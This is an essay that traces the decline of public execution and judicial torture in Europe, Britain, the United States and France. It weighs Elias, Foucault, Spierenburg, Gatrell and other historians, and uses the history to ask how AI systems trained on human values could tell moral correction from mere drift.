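# What the decline of public execution teaches about detecting moral error in learned values

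## What public execution was, when it ended, and what a moral error is

A public execution is a judicial killing that the general public may attend, rather than only a few official witnesses. Nearly every society has practised it at some time. Between about 1770 and 1940 much of Europe, North America and East Asia gave it up, and historians still disagree about why. People in most countries now find the practice distasteful. Its decline is therefore a good case for studying how people could discover that something almost everyone around them accepts is wrong.

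On Monday 19 August 1616 a hangman in Hamburg broke a carpenter on the wheel. Taylor, an English visitor, described the execution in *Taylor's Travels*. The carpenter had stolen a goose, and he killed his small stepdaughter with a hatchet after she left the door open and the goose's owner saw him plucking it. At noon great crowds walked half a mile beyond the city gates to an enclosure with a wall and a ditch, where the prisoner climbed a mound of earth built high enough for people to see him from a quarter of a mile around. On the way a clergyman had urged him to repent, and his keepers had made him drunk, as was the custom. Four men stretched him on his back with halters. The hangman smashed one of his legs with a wheel about the size of a coach's front wheel, paused, then smashed the other leg, the arms and the chest. He aimed the last blow at the neck, but missed and broke the jaw. Then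 he spread the corpse on the wheel and set it on a post ten or twelve feet high, to remain until birds or weather had consumed it. Twenty posts with wheels, pieces of wheels or spiked heads stood at the site.

Taylor was a comic writer who claimed a traveller's right to report "all that he hears and sees, and more too". But he presents this killing as something he saw, and *A Global History of Execution and the Criminal Corpse* (Ward, 2015) treats the display of the body as typical of the practice. The order of the blows was a matter of policy. Death was slow if the hangman worked from the legs upwards and quick if he started at the neck. Courts could also fix the number of blows, or the delay before the last, to adjust the pain.

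The authorities killed people in public and displayed their bodies for several reasons. One was to deter crime. Early modern states had no well-developed police and few other serious punishments, so they relied on frightening examples. In 1461 the council of Strasbourg complained that its gallows stood empty, "as if no thief were punished here", because the hangman cut bodies down soon after death. It ordered that they stay up to scare people out of stealing. Rulers who feared rebellion at home and war with their neighbours also used spectacular killings to display their power and assert that they alone could use violence. Amsterdam put its gallows field beside a main shipping route into the city, where arriving travellers would see it. Displaying the body also shamed the offender and the family. Being denied burial marked the dead person as an outcast, and relatives petitioned for the body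 or stole it.

It is hard to say how far any of this worked on the people watching because, as Ward warns, most of the evidence records what the ruling elite thought ordinary people believed. Individual cases differ. Vincent Davis, arrested in London in 1725 for killing his wife, expected to hang and begged only that surgeons not dissect him. Bryan Sheehen, a Massachusetts rapist, sold his own body to a doctor before his execution in 1772. A newspaper reported that in 1761 a gang of bargemen in Oxfordshire carried off Isaac Darkin's body before it could be dissected and buried it to the sound of church bells.

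### Torment, display and the death penalty

"The end of public execution" covers three practices that governments gave up, often generations apart: torment before death, the public display of the killing and the corpse, and the death penalty itself. Historians of punishment often group torment with the mutilation and exposure of the corpse, since courts added both to the death sentence. This report calls them aggravated punishment. Concealment means moving executions out of public view while keeping the death penalty.

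In 1749 Friedrich II of Prussia ordered hangmen to strangle the condemned before breaking them on the wheel, without letting the spectators notice. He wanted to spare prisoners the agony but have the crowd believe they suffered it. France and Brussels later adopted the same measure. In England, from the mid-seventeenth century, executioners almost always strangled women before burning them. By the eighteenth century, executioners in Western Europe did most of their burning, breaking and dismembering on people who were already dead.

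| Practice | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torment | 1749 | Prussia orders secret strangling before the wheel |
| | 1790 | England abolishes the burning of women, whom executioners had long strangled first |
| | 1791 | France makes beheading the only method of execution |
| Display of the corpse | 1811 to the 1820s | Württemberg and Prussia, then most other German states, stop exposing bodies |
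| | 1832 and 1834 | England ends dissection as a punishment, then hanging in chains |
| Killing in public | 1830 | Connecticut becomes the first US state to require private executions |
| | 1868 | Britain moves hangings inside prisons |
| | 1937 | Missouri hangs Roscoe Jackson, often cited as the last public execution in the United States |
| | 1939 | France moves the guillotine into prison courtyards |
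| Death penalty | 1969 | Britain largely abolishes it |
| | 1981 | France abolishes it |
| | 2026 | The United States, Japan and China still have it |

The German states later moved executions indoors too, and Germany has since abolished the death penalty. Japan and China reformed their punishments while foreign powers watched and judged them, so their chronology is different in kind.

The date a law changed can be earlier or later than the date a punishment stopped being used. The last woman burned in England, Catherine Murphy, died in March 1789, according to the reference site Capital Punishment UK, and Parliament changed the law the year after. The gap was far longer for treason. Capital Punishment UK's *Hanging, drawing and quartering* puts the end of live disembowelling about a century before 1870, when the Forfeiture Act removed drawing and quartering from the statute book. Public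 hanging, by contrast, continued almost until the ban. William Calcraft hanged Michael Barrett in London on 26 May 1868 before a crowd that stretched nearly to Smithfield, and the new Act came into force three days later, according to COVE's *The End of Public Executions*.

Executions could continue in private for decades after they stopped being public. Britain hanged people until 1964, according to ianVisits' *The anniversary of the last public execution in the UK*, 96 years after its last public hanging. France used the guillotine in private for 38 years, until 1977. The United States still executes people out of public view. On 5 December 2026 the US Army executed Nidal Hasan, who had murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. A firing squad shot him inside a warehouse on the base, according to Slayton (2026), *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad*. Fifty-five victims and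 relatives watched, according to Pantazi (2026), *U.S. military executes Fort Hood shooter by firing squad*. That is a large audience for a modern execution, but the general public could not attend.

Nidal Hasan's execution was nearly livestreamed to the public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the stream on 7 October, as Death Penalty Information Center's *President Trump Announces the Military Will Not Publicly Livestream Nidal Hasan’s Execution* (2026) records. Critics in both parties objected, and President Trump dropped the plan eight days later. In his statement, which appears in ABC News' *Trump announces Nidal Hasan execution 'will not be streamed'* (2026), he said a stream "might have been a strong deterrent" but that many well-meaning people would rather not watch. The Strasbourg council would have recognised the old deterrence argument. Trump's other point concerns the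 viewers' comfort and does not concede that a public killing would have been wrong.

### An uneven decline

The shift from public executions on the Hamburg mound to executions in prison yards was uneven. In Chester, where the court records are unusually complete, Ward gives about nine executions a year in the 1580s and nearly seventeen a year in the 1620s. The number then fell to ten in the whole first decade of the eighteenth century. Nuremberg and Frankfurt followed a similar pattern, and by the end of the seventeenth century their execution rates were roughly 15 percent of what they had been a hundred years before. An observer in 1700 might reasonably have thought that execution was disappearing.

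In Amsterdam, by contrast, executions rose from 151 in the second half of the seventeenth century to 281 between 1701 and 1750. Breakings on the wheel rose from 4 to 36, or from under 3 percent of executions to almost 13 percent, so the courts were also choosing a harsher death more often. In a separate count of 390 Amsterdam death sentences from 1650 to 1750, more than half ordered the exposure of the body.

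Legislators elsewhere also made executions harsher. In 1729 Maryland's legislators, alarmed by murders that slaves had committed, let judges order that an offender's right hand be cut off before the hanging and that the head and quarters be displayed afterwards. The English Murder Act of 1752 made dissection a regular part of the punishment for murder for the first time, and over the next eighty years courts in England and Wales sentenced about a thousand people to it. In England and Ireland, hanging in chains seems to have become more common between about 1740 and the 1770s.

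The number of hangings in London rose and fell with circumstances. Capital Punishment UK counts 434 hangings ordered by the London and Middlesex courts from 1784 to 1793, then 165 in the next ten years and 119 in the ten after that. The number fell partly because, from 1788, judges could again send convicts overseas, this time to Australia, instead of hanging them. Executions rose again in the 1810s during a panic about crime after the Napoleonic wars. Just before the law reforms of the 1820s and 1830s, London was hanging people more often than in most of the previous two centuries.

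These are raw counts of what courts did, not adjusted for population or the amount of crime, and they are weak evidence about anyone's moral views. They do show how little people at the time could have learned from a trend. Anyone who projected Amsterdam's record forward from 1750 would have predicted more use of the wheel and more bodies on the gallows field, but the Netherlands abolished the exposure of corpses in 1795.

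### Moral error, correction and drift

A moral error is a widely accepted moral belief or practice that is mistaken by some stated standard. The standard cannot be derived from the chronology. One such standard is that nobody may impose suffering or degradation on a person, guilty or innocent, beyond what a legitimate purpose requires. By that standard, the Hamburg execution was an error if a quick death out of sight would have served the city as well. That depends partly on the deterrent effect of public killing, which is still disputed.

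Calling public execution an error is a moral judgement, and the history alone does not prove it. A strict retributivist, who thinks that punishment should repay the crime in kind, could say that a man who split a child's skull over an open door deserved to be broken on the wheel. The dates in the table do not refute that view, because they show only that governments stopped acting on it.

It also matters which practice is considered the error. Torment is the easiest to condemn by the standard above, because death without it removes the offender just as surely. Publicity is less clear, since the objection might be that it degraded the condemned or that it coarsened the crowd, and moving executions inside prisons meets both objections. For people who think the killing itself is wrong, the 1868 Act hid the error without ending it. People still disagree about the death penalty. In the November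 2026 Gallup poll that Pantazi cites, 49 percent of US adults supported it for murder, the lowest share since 1966, in a year when Florida alone executed a record 21 people.

A moral revision is a lasting change in what a society accepts as right, whether or not the change is an improvement. A revision that removes an error is a correction, and one that only replaces one opinion with another is drift. People who grow up after either kind of change tend to find the new view obvious, so it is hard for them to tell which kind occurred. The reformers' motives don't settle the question either. The Dutch stopped displaying corpses in response to residents who complained of the sight and smell, and magistrates who thought the bodies horrible for travellers. These complaints were on behalf of the living. The change may still have been a correction, which would mean that a society can remove an error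 without identifying it.

Anyone who builds a machine that learns its values from people faces the same difficulty. Value learning means training an AI system to act on values inferred from human text, choices or ratings, because nobody has a complete set of rules to give it. To build a chatbot, for example, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which also teaches it how people write about right and wrong. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they think is better. Further training on these comparisons, called preference data, makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers also add principles written by people. All the moral guidance in this process therefore comes from human judgements made at particular times and places.

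Suppose someone had built such a system in Hamburg in 1616 from the city's laws, sermons and verdicts, with raters drawn from the people who went to watch the execution. Could it have detected the moral error? Its sources might have conflicted. Taylor called the execution "terrible" and "horrid", but a few lines later he joked that it made English hanging look like "a flea-biting". After describing more torture, he told funny stories about hangmen to relieve the unpleasantness. A system trained on his book would have had both the horror and the jokes to learn from, with nothing in the book to show which was the mistake.

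## Two explanations of the decline in Europe: changed feeling and changed methods of control

Taylor called the carpenter's death horrid in 1616, so horror at an execution was not new in the eighteenth century. To explain why European governments gave up public execution, we need to know what changed later.

Most historians start from one of two explanations. The sociologist Norbert Elias and his followers think the people who held power came to find the sight of suffering hard to bear. The philosopher Michel Foucault and his followers think governments found steadier ways to keep people in order, and the frightening spectacle of public execution became useless to them, or even dangerous.

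### How distaste could end a spectacle

Elias's *The Civilizing Process* (1939) is mostly about manners. Elias read etiquette books from the Middle Ages onwards and noticed that adults gradually learned to hide things they had once done in company, such as spitting. In another of his examples, medieval hosts carved whole animals in front of their guests, while later hosts left the carving to the kitchen, so guests still ate meat but no longer had to look at a carcass.

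He explained this by the growth of the state. A medieval lord kept his own armed men and settled quarrels by force. As kings took over the right to use force, a noble who wanted to advance had to win favour at court, where controlling his temper helped him. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, an ambitious middle class copied upper-class manners. Children learned this restraint so early that it no longer felt like a rule, and as adults they automatically felt disgust at violence and bodily functions. Ward calls this last step "conscience formation".

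Elias wrote little about punishment. The Dutch historian Pieter Spierenburg filled that gap with *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984), much of which concerns the courts of Amsterdam. Spierenburg thinks that early modern spectators mostly approved of a convict's suffering, and that sensitivity to it grew slowly and mainly among the elite. By the early nineteenth century, so many powerful people found the sight intolerable that the authorities could no longer punish living or dead bodies in public. As Ward stresses, these people could want pain and death out of sight without objecting to them as punishments. Spierenburg's account therefore explains particularly well why hangings were moved behind prison walls, much as carving had been moved into the kitchen.

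Spierenburg also points to a change outside the courts. After about 1750, dead bodies disappeared from art and public anatomy lessons as well as from punishment. This is good evidence for a change in feeling, because governments did not use paintings of corpses to control their subjects. England fits this explanation poorly. The Murder Act of 1752 sent more bodies to public dissection, and it stayed in force for eighty years, while people were supposedly coming to find the sight unbearable.

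### How control could make it unnecessary

Foucault opens *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the 1757 execution in Paris of Robert-François Damiens, who had wounded Louis XV with a knife. Executioners tore Damiens' flesh with red-hot pincers, and then horses pulled him apart. Foucault follows this with the timetable of a Paris institution for young prisoners from about eighty years later, with fixed hours for getting up, praying, working and going to bed. He tries to explain in the book how punishment changed from one to the other.

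In Foucault's explanation, a weak king without an effective police force could catch few offenders, so he made a terrible example of some of them in public. Linders (2002), in *The Execution Spectacle and State Legitimacy*, points out that the crowd in this theory is both the target of the display and a witness the king needs. But spectators who were supposed to come away frightened could instead mock the authorities and make a hero of the criminal. Foucault thought that by the middle of the eighteenth century, officials no longer trusted the crowd to learn the intended lesson from watching a criminal suffer.

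Meanwhile states were building bureaucracies, along with prisons, asylums and workhouses where staff could watch people all day and correct small faults. These institutions could control more people, more reliably, than occasional public executions could. Killing in public then carried a risk and brought little benefit, and hiding executions helped protect the state's authority. In Foucault's view, the reformers' expressions of horror were at best a superficial effect of this change and at worst a cover for a society that was coming to resemble a prison.

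The sociologist David Garland gives a less sinister version. He is largely responsible for the argument that early modern states relied on frightening examples because they were insecure and had no police. He adds that rulers had used executions mainly to proclaim their own power, but during the early modern period they increasingly justified them as a way to control crime. An execution that impressed the crowd served the first purpose but could still fail to deter crime. Once officials defended public execution as crime control, a crowd full of pickpockets counted as evidence against the practice. Garland also attributes part of the decline to democracy and more humane feeling.

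### What rulers kept and what they dropped

Elias and Foucault both start from the growth of the state, so evidence that states grew stronger does not help to choose between them. Rulers of a secure state might give up terror because they came to dislike it or because they no longer needed it. A more useful test is which parts of the old executions rulers dropped, which they kept, and when.

Much of the torment in executions disappeared early. Amsterdam burned its last victim at the stake in 1696. German courts gradually stopped drowning people and burying them alive, and by 1700 they beheaded nearly everyone they put to death. Where breaking on the wheel survived, executioners more often began at the neck, and many tried to kill with the first blow. English executioners usually left traitors hanging until they were dead before cutting them open. Ward dates most of these changes to the seventeenth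 century, well before the modern prison appeared and the officials in Foucault's account lost faith in the spectacle. Even the sentence on Damiens was old-fashioned, since the French judges copied it from a case of 1610.

The timing fits Spierenburg's explanation better than Foucault's, but only for the torment of living prisoners. The same authorities continued to inflict violence on corpses for another century or more. In early nineteenth-century Bavaria, officials still required the executioner's assistant to show the severed head to the crowd from all four sides of the scaffold. It is odd that so many violent sights remained if the change came from a growing distaste for seeing violence.

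Friedrich II's order of 1749, which had hangmen secretly strangle prisoners before breaking them on the wheel, shows the difference most clearly. It kept the public spectacle but spared prisoners the pain of the wheel. The motive that fits is the one Ward gives, concern about the pain itself. If Friedrich had cared only about control, he would have gained nothing by the change, because pain that a crowd wrongly believes in frightens it as much as real pain, and he would have risked somebody noticing. Nor would mere dislike of the sight explain the order, since he could then have abolished the wheel or moved it indoors.

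The order was a single king's decision, though France and Brussels later copied it. It matters because it shows that concern for a condemned person's suffering could affect policy even when the change didn't benefit the authorities or reduce the spectators' distress. It doesn't show that Prussia's rulers had turned against frightening displays, since the Prussian law code of 1794 required courts to carry out the sentence, as far as possible, on the corpse of any convict who committed suicide first, in order to deter others.

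The Dutch decision of 1795 to stop exposing corpses looks like a better case for distaste, since people complained about the sight and the smell. Some called the practice a relic "of the barbarity of former times". But Spierenburg himself also gives a reason related to control. Killing a man in the town square set an example for residents, while hanging his body beside the road or the harbour warned strangers that they were entering a city that enforced its laws. That warning had no purpose once the Dutch began to think of themselves as living in one nation rather than a collection of cities.

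Neither reason explains the date very well. Gallows fields had always stunk, and Amsterdam had renovated its standing gallows as recently as the 1760s. But in January 1795, revolutionaries backed by a French army overthrew the old Dutch Republic, and a new regime has its own reasons to remove the old one's monuments. Changed feelings may have made the gallows fields easy to abolish, but the revolution better explains the timing.

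Ireland is harder to explain with Spierenburg's account. James Kelly, in a chapter of Ward's edited volume, describes Irish punishment fluctuating through the eighteenth century with no steady trend. The authorities hanged more bodies in chains in the middle decades, when serial killers and rural unrest alarmed them. In the 1790s, when rebels threatened Protestant rule, they displayed severed heads in public. A distaste that had taken generations to grow should not have vanished in a decade. It might have persisted but been outweighed by fear, in which case it was too weak to explain much. Garland would expect an insecure government to fall back on terror. Kelly warns against treating this as simple colonial brutality, because Irish courts executed fewer people per capita for property crimes than courts in south-east England did.

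English officials sometimes hanged offenders where they had committed the crime, and usually left the body there in chains. Poole's *'For the benefit of example'* covers this practice from 1720 to 1830. It was expensive and time-consuming, it risked disorder, and local people objected. Officials valued it anyway and kept promoting it until they quietly abandoned it in 1830. They thought a hanging among the offender's neighbours, at a place they associated with the crime, would move people in a way that one at the usual gallows could not.

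Over the same years many English towns abolished the long procession to the gallows. London did so in 1783, when it moved hangings from Tyburn to the street outside Newgate prison. According to Poole, officials did this because the processions were expensive and sometimes disorderly, and seemed to do little good. So the same class of people gave up one public ritual and paid extra for another, depending on which they thought worked. This counts against Foucault's chronology, in which officials had lost confidence in such displays decades earlier, but it supports his picture of officials who judged a punishment by its effect on the audience. It gives Spierenburg's account little support unless the distaste was felt mainly by the residents who objected, and nobody listened to them for most of a century.

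The colonies raise a further difficulty. Clare Anderson, also in Ward's volume, shows that mutilation remained part of capital sentences in parts of the British Empire long after it had gone from Britain. After a slave revolt in Antigua in 1736, the authorities burned fifty-eight people alive, broke five on the wheel and starved six to death in chains. English writers of the period boasted that their laws, unlike those of the continent, allowed no such lingering deaths. Whatever aversion to cruelty they had developed depended on where the suffering took place and who was suffering. Garland's description of a weak and frightened state fits a Caribbean slave colony well. Elias could reply that Antigua was far from London and that people become sensitive to what happens in front of them.

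### Squeamishness and sympathy

The historian V. A. C. Gatrell turned that last point into a general objection. In *The Hanging Tree* (1994), a history of English hangings, Gatrell distinguished squeamishness, the wish not to see suffering, from sympathy, the wish for it to stop. Shutting the window as the cart passes on its way to the gallows satisfies only the first wish. Gatrell thought that the polite classes of late Georgian England were mostly squeamish. Their pity was real, but they gave it to a few appealing prisoners and let the others hang, and it often had more to do with their opinion of themselves than with the person on the scaffold.

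Gatrell also thought that Spierenburg had the order of events wrong for England. Hangings nationwide were most frequent in the 1820s, just before Parliament repealed the death penalty for most crimes, and then collapsed within a few years. Slowly rising sensitivity should have produced a slow decline. Gatrell concluded that "there was a revolution in sensibilities because the code was collapsing already". The courts were sentencing so many people to death that the government could hang only a fraction of them without disgusting the public, so the death penalty stopped being a credible threat.

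The London figures weaken this part of the case. Hangings there had dropped by more than half after 1788, so the system was shrinking long before its supposed sudden end. The argument also has a gap. If the government could not hang everyone because the public would not stand for it, then public feeling was limiting the government, and Gatrell needs to explain where that limit came from, since Tudor crowds had put up with far more. His distinction between squeamishness and sympathy survives both criticisms and is the more valuable part of the book.

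Devereaux (2023) attributes the change to the growth of towns and the public culture that came with it. Unlike Elias's courtiers, townspeople lived close to the gallows. They objected to drawn-out executions in their streets and to the behaviour of the people who came to watch. At least for England, this explanation has fewer steps and is more believable than one that starts with medieval lords. It also helps to explain why complaints about sight, smell, noise and disorder so often came together. These critics may still have been squeamish, but their arguments in Parliament about the effect on crowds did not depend on that.

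Many German states abolished public executions in the nineteenth century. Richard Evans, the main historian of the German death penalty, points to another source of the distaste, people's experience of death in general. As Ward summarises the argument, death and suffering became less frequent and moved into hospitals, where nobody saw them, and people who met death less often found it frightening and embarrassing. The sight of an executed body would therefore shock them more than it shocked people who had washed their own dead relatives.

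This is plausible for the later nineteenth century but not for its beginning. Württemberg and Prussia stopped exposing corpses in 1811, when many Germans still died young and at home. Death rates did not fall decisively for about another sixty years.

Changing religious beliefs fit the early dates better. Exposing the corpse was terrible partly because many people thought it harmed the dead. Evans describes it as a last form of degradation, and some contemporaries thought that a body hanging in chains, between heaven and earth, kept the soul from its rest. In Paris at the time of the Revolution, the representatives of the commoners wanted executed people to have an ordinary grave and a death certificate that did not mention how they died. A German appeal court stated the newer view in 1853: "death expiates all guilt here on earth". Judges who believe that have no reason to go on punishing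 a corpse. Their opinion about death can change without people becoming more squeamish or policing getting better.

### From the crowd to the newspaper reader

The American case shows what officials did after they got rid of the crowd. Linders studied how critics and authorities talked about American execution audiences from 1833 to 1937, and how the authorities then rearranged the event. She found three worries about the crowds of the early nineteenth century: that their rowdiness made a solemn killing look like a holiday, that the violence might brutalise poorer spectators instead of improving them, and that a large gathering might turn on the officials in charge.

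The first reformers wanted to move the gallows into the jail yard and leave the crowd outside. Over the following century, the authorities cut the audience from thousands to a handful, replaced mixed crowds with male witnesses and a popular audience with a professional one, gave up the rope for more "scientific" methods, and moved the job from the county to the state. By the end, executions had little in common with what the first reformers had wanted. Linders argues that the audience mattered throughout. A rowdy crowd had made executions look disreputable, and solemn witnesses were there to make them look respectable. Officials also had to worry about people they could not choose, both those waiting outside the prison gates and those reading the newspapers.

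This fits neither European explanation neatly. Linders doubts that humane feeling can explain the direction of change, because people appealed to it in defending both public and private executions, and both hanging and the electric chair. But she thinks Foucault's followers underrate humane feeling. Once a state has declared itself humane, its critics can use the declaration against it, even if the officials who made it were insincere. Other writers she discusses connect the change to democracy, because politicians in 1830s America and 1860s England were extending the vote and were nervous of crowds.

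Linders's most telling evidence is that many opponents of the death penalty fought the move to private executions, because they thought the ugliness of a public hanging was their best argument for abolition. Some states did abolish the penalty, including Michigan, Rhode Island and Wisconsin around the middle of the nineteenth century. Support for abolition tended to surge after a particularly scandalous execution, and concealment made such scandals rarer. Linders treats concealment as one of a series of compromises, and it let governments answer complaints about the crowd while keeping the penalty.

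According to Evans's *Justice Seen, Justice Done?*, France kept public executions but sharply restricted who could attend, at about the time other countries were moving them inside prisons. The political scientist Emmanuel Taïeb studied what followed, from 1870 to 1939, in *Hiding the Guillotine*. He combined documents on 566 executions with police files, newspaper reports and an executioner's notebooks to compare what the state arranged with what the public read.

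Taïeb credits the press with a leading part in ending public executions. Journalists had access when soldiers kept ordinary spectators back, and their reports reached far more people than could have stood in the square. The journalists also described the onlookers, usually with contempt, and attacked the scene as unworthy of a civilised country. France's last public execution was in June 1939, when Eugen Weidmann, a German who had murdered six people, was guillotined outside the prison at Versailles. Photographers took pictures in full daylight and the papers printed them. A week later the government banned public executions but kept the guillotine.

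The French case is hard to explain if hiding executions is simply a way to hide power. Newspapers had already made executions more widely known than ever, and the government was embarrassed in 1939 because it had lost control of the pictures. But the photographs of Weidmann's execution could only embarrass it because a large part of the public already thought a decent country did not behave like that. The French case therefore involves both changed feeling and changed methods of control.

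### Theft, violence and the language of the Old Bailey

Most of the evidence so far consists of laws, orders and the opinions of educated people. The records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, contain the words of much more ordinary people. In Nautilus' *When Theft Was Worse Than Murder* (2014), Simon DeDeo describes the trial of John Randal on 9 September 1674. Randal faced charges of stealing silver plate and other goods and of killing his housekeeper, and the court listed the theft first. DeDeo thinks this was natural at a time when people valued the protection of property at least as highly as human happiness.

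DeDeo and his colleagues Sara Klingenstein and Tim Hitchcock looked for the moment when that stopped being natural. Their study, *The civilizing process in London's Old Bailey* (2014), used the trial records from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth. They sorted the words spoken in court into groups of synonyms, so that different words for a blow counted as the same thing, and divided the trials into violent and non-violent according to the charge. Then they measured how far the two sets of trials differed in the groups of words people used, which is in effect how easily someone could guess the type of charge from the testimony alone.

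In the late eighteenth century the two kinds of trial were almost indistinguishable, but they slowly became more different over a very long period. The researchers tried to separate the effects of bureaucratic changes in the court from those of wider cultural changes, and concluded that Londoners had gradually come to treat violence as a distinct kind of wrong. As their title indicates, they read this as support for Elias. Feelings about violence that changed over generations would produce a long, steady trend like this one, whereas Gatrell's sudden collapse would not.

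The best quantitative evidence for changed feeling is a study of how people in court talked about private violence, such as stabbings and beatings. The study did not measure attitudes toward hanging the offenders. Attitudes toward violence and toward hanging can move in opposite directions, since someone who comes to regard murder as far worse than theft may well want murderers to suffer more.

When theft and murder both carried the death penalty in the eighteenth century, the law could mark murder as worse only by adding something to the hanging. *Punishing the Criminal Corpse, 1700-1840*, a history of these additions, argues that Parliament met this need with the Murder Act. Dissecting murderers' bodies or hanging them in chains created a scale of penalties within the death penalty, which remained useful as long as courts still hanged thieves. According to the same book, hanging in chains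 declined rapidly just after 1800. Parliament abolished the last of these punishments in the early 1830s, when it was also repealing the death penalty for property crimes. Once only murderers were hanged, hanging was enough to mark them out. So a growing sense that violence was especially serious could first have made executions crueller and later made the extra cruelty unnecessary, without any change in how people felt about a criminal's body.

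### Whether anyone had perceived a wrong

If Spierenburg is right, the people who ended the spectacle had mainly noticed their own distress at watching it. Such a feeling often leads people to stop doing something wrong, but it depends on how visible the suffering is, not how bad it is. The Dutch magistrates who thought the gallows horrible for travellers would have had no complaint if the road had run somewhere else. A hanging in a prison yard can be as painful for the person hanged as one in the street, but it offends far fewer people.

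If Foucault is right, officials gave up public torture only because it was failing to frighten the crowds, and they would have kept it if it had worked. Any reduction in cruelty would then have been a by-product, and the talk of humanity a later attempt to make a practical decision look noble. The later disapproval of public torture could still be correct, since people can arrive at a true belief for bad reasons, but recognizing that the practice was wrong would have played no part in ending it.

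Friedrich's order fits neither explanation, which makes it the best evidence that someone in power had perceived at least part of the wrong. He stopped a pain that he did not have to watch and that the public would still believe was being inflicted. He recognised that the torment was excessive but still thought it proper to smash a corpse in front of a crowd, which suggests that people can notice one wrong in a bad practice without seeing the others.

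Later generations were confident that they fully understood the decline. A nineteenth-century English writer in the *Psychological Quarterly Retrospect*, who lived near a pit where a murderer had once hung in chains, credited the change to "better taste, the result of better feelings", which came in turn from experience and better understanding. The writer thought people had learned that barbarities provoke the crimes they are meant to suppress, and that society should be above revenge. This account combines four different reasons without distinguishing them: a change in taste, a change in feeling, a factual claim about what provokes crime, and a moral principle against revenge. The writer also remarked, "The common consent erected the gibbet, and the common consent has removed it." If general agreement was wrong when it supported the gibbet, it is not enough to show that removing the gibbet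 was right.

Both explanations are about the people who ran the executions and rarely mention the people about to be executed, some of whom stated the objection clearly. In 1750, two years before Parliament passed the Murder Act, a convicted forger named William Smith declared that losing his life was "a sufficient punishment for my crimes" even in the eyes of strict justice. "Why should inhumanity lay her butchering hands on an inoffensive carcase?" he asked, and begged for a grave. He was hardly a neutral judge, and he may have been thinking mostly of his own body. But he objected that the law would do more to him than its purpose required, and his objection did not depend on anyone having to watch.

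## Argument and evidence in England up to the ban of 1868

In 1750, William Smith pleaded that losing his life was punishment enough. The Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria made a similar point as a general principle in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), arguing that a just punishment is only as severe as it must be to deter other people. According to *See No Evil* (McLaughlin, 2009), a history of the British ban on public executions, English reformers were still citing Beccaria's book a century later. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham also argued in 1789 that punishment is itself an evil, so a state should use the mildest punishment that works.

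Beccaria also made claims about the effects of executions. He thought they teach cruelty, because a state that kills in front of a crowd makes life seem to have little value. He thought they deter badly, because the shock soon wears off, whereas a convict at hard labour is a lasting example. He also thought that juries reluctant to send a man to his death acquit guilty people, which weakens deterrence because a likely punishment deters better than a harsh one.

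A person could accept Beccaria's principle and still find these claims false. People in England argued mostly about the claims, and Parliament kept a detailed record of the argument.

### From Courvoisier's hanging to the Act

On 6 July 1840, the novelists William Makepeace Thackeray and Charles Dickens watched the hanging outside Newgate prison of François Courvoisier, a Swiss valet who had murdered his master. Thackeray described his revulsion the next month in an essay, "Going to See a Man Hanged". Dickens had hired a room facing the gallows, and almost six years later he wrote five letters to a newspaper against the death penalty.

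In his letter *To the Editors of the Daily News, 28 February 1846*, Dickens recalled that he had seen no sorrow or fear in the crowd at Courvoisier's hanging, only "ribaldry, debauchery, levity, drunkenness". He also admitted that, although he and his friends detested Courvoisier, any of them would have saved the man if they could, because the sight was so vile that the law seemed "as bad as he, or worse".

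In November 1849 Dickens watched the hanging of a married couple, the Mannings, at Horsemonger Lane gaol in London, and wrote to the papers again. He said that the horrors of the gibbet and the crime "faded in my mind" beside the behaviour of the spectators, in a passage reprinted in an 1850 journal article, *Capital Punishments*. The letter ended with an appeal for private executions, according to the Otago Daily Times (1949). Three days after the hanging, he wrote in *To Harriett Scott Russell, 16 November 1849* that he doubted many intelligent people would defend public ones. So in under four years he had gone from publicly demanding the abolition of the death penalty to asking only that executions be private. He may have changed his mind, or he may only have been asking for what he thought he could get.

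In 1856 a committee of the House of Lords recommended private executions, but the government did nothing. In 1864 it appointed a Royal Commission, a panel that studies a question and proposes laws, to look at the death penalty as a whole. Its twelve members heard witnesses on fifteen days and sent questions to countries including Prussia and Venezuela. They could not agree on whether to abolish the penalty. They split seven to five in favour of moving executions inside prisons, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

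Gathorne Hardy, one of the seven, later became Home Secretary and brought in the bill that became the Act of 1868. It provided for officials to witness each hanging and for a coroner's jury to hold an inquest on the body. The Commons approved the bill in principle by 181 votes to 25.

*The Times* opposed ending public executions almost until the ban. In August 1868, after the first private hanging, the paper called the change one of those reforms that "seem so simple and unobjectionable" once somebody has made them. McGowen, in *Civilizing Punishment* (1994), notes that nobody demonstrated against it and that even the old arguments for publicity disappeared.

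### What the reformers objected to

Hardy began with deterrence. He assumed that nobody would want a spectacle as ghastly as a public execution unless it prevented crime, and argued that hidden executions prevented more crime. His evidence came from places that already hid their executions. A Colonel Henderson, who had managed convicts in Western Australia and had seen both public and hidden executions, thought people were more frightened when a man vanished from the courtroom and they knew they would never see him again.

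This was an experienced official's opinion, not a measurement. Charles Gilpin, who led the case for abolition in the Commons, replied that nobody could form a just opinion on the point, because some prisoners enjoyed showing off on the scaffold while others, especially women, dreaded the publicity most. Sir George Bowyer, who wanted to keep executions public, thought the theory of mysterious disappearance "a little too poetical" for the people it was meant to frighten.

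The complaint about the crowd applied Beccaria's claim about cruelty to only one class. Hardy said that public hangings drew the very worst classes, who went in groups and kept up their courage with low songs and jokes. Duncan M'Laren, who had to attend two executions in Scotland, was convinced that they brutalised many of the spectators. McGowen points out that the reformers constantly repeated this complaint but ignored the respectable people who still attended and the murderers who were not poor.

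Other speakers were worried about the dignity of the state. John Hibbert thought that no one "anxious to promote civilization" could want such scenes to continue. He also complained that the authorities in Manchester had needed troops and large numbers of special constables to hang some Irishmen who had killed a policeman. Foucault would expect officials to worry about crowds in this way, but he dates those worries a hundred years earlier.

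Hardy left the condemned prisoner until last, saying that applause or hooting from a mob would distract him from his prayers. This was a real concern for the prisoner, but for his soul rather than his pain. McGowen found that what the condemned suffered at the moment of death "scarcely entered into the debate". Although it was widely known that a hanging could turn into slow strangulation, hardly anyone was interested when Charles Neate, another of the commissioners, proposed finding a "less painful mode of execution". The Royal Commission's report summarised its evidence under headings that included juries, appeals, infanticide and irreversible mistakes, but it had no heading for the pain of hanging.

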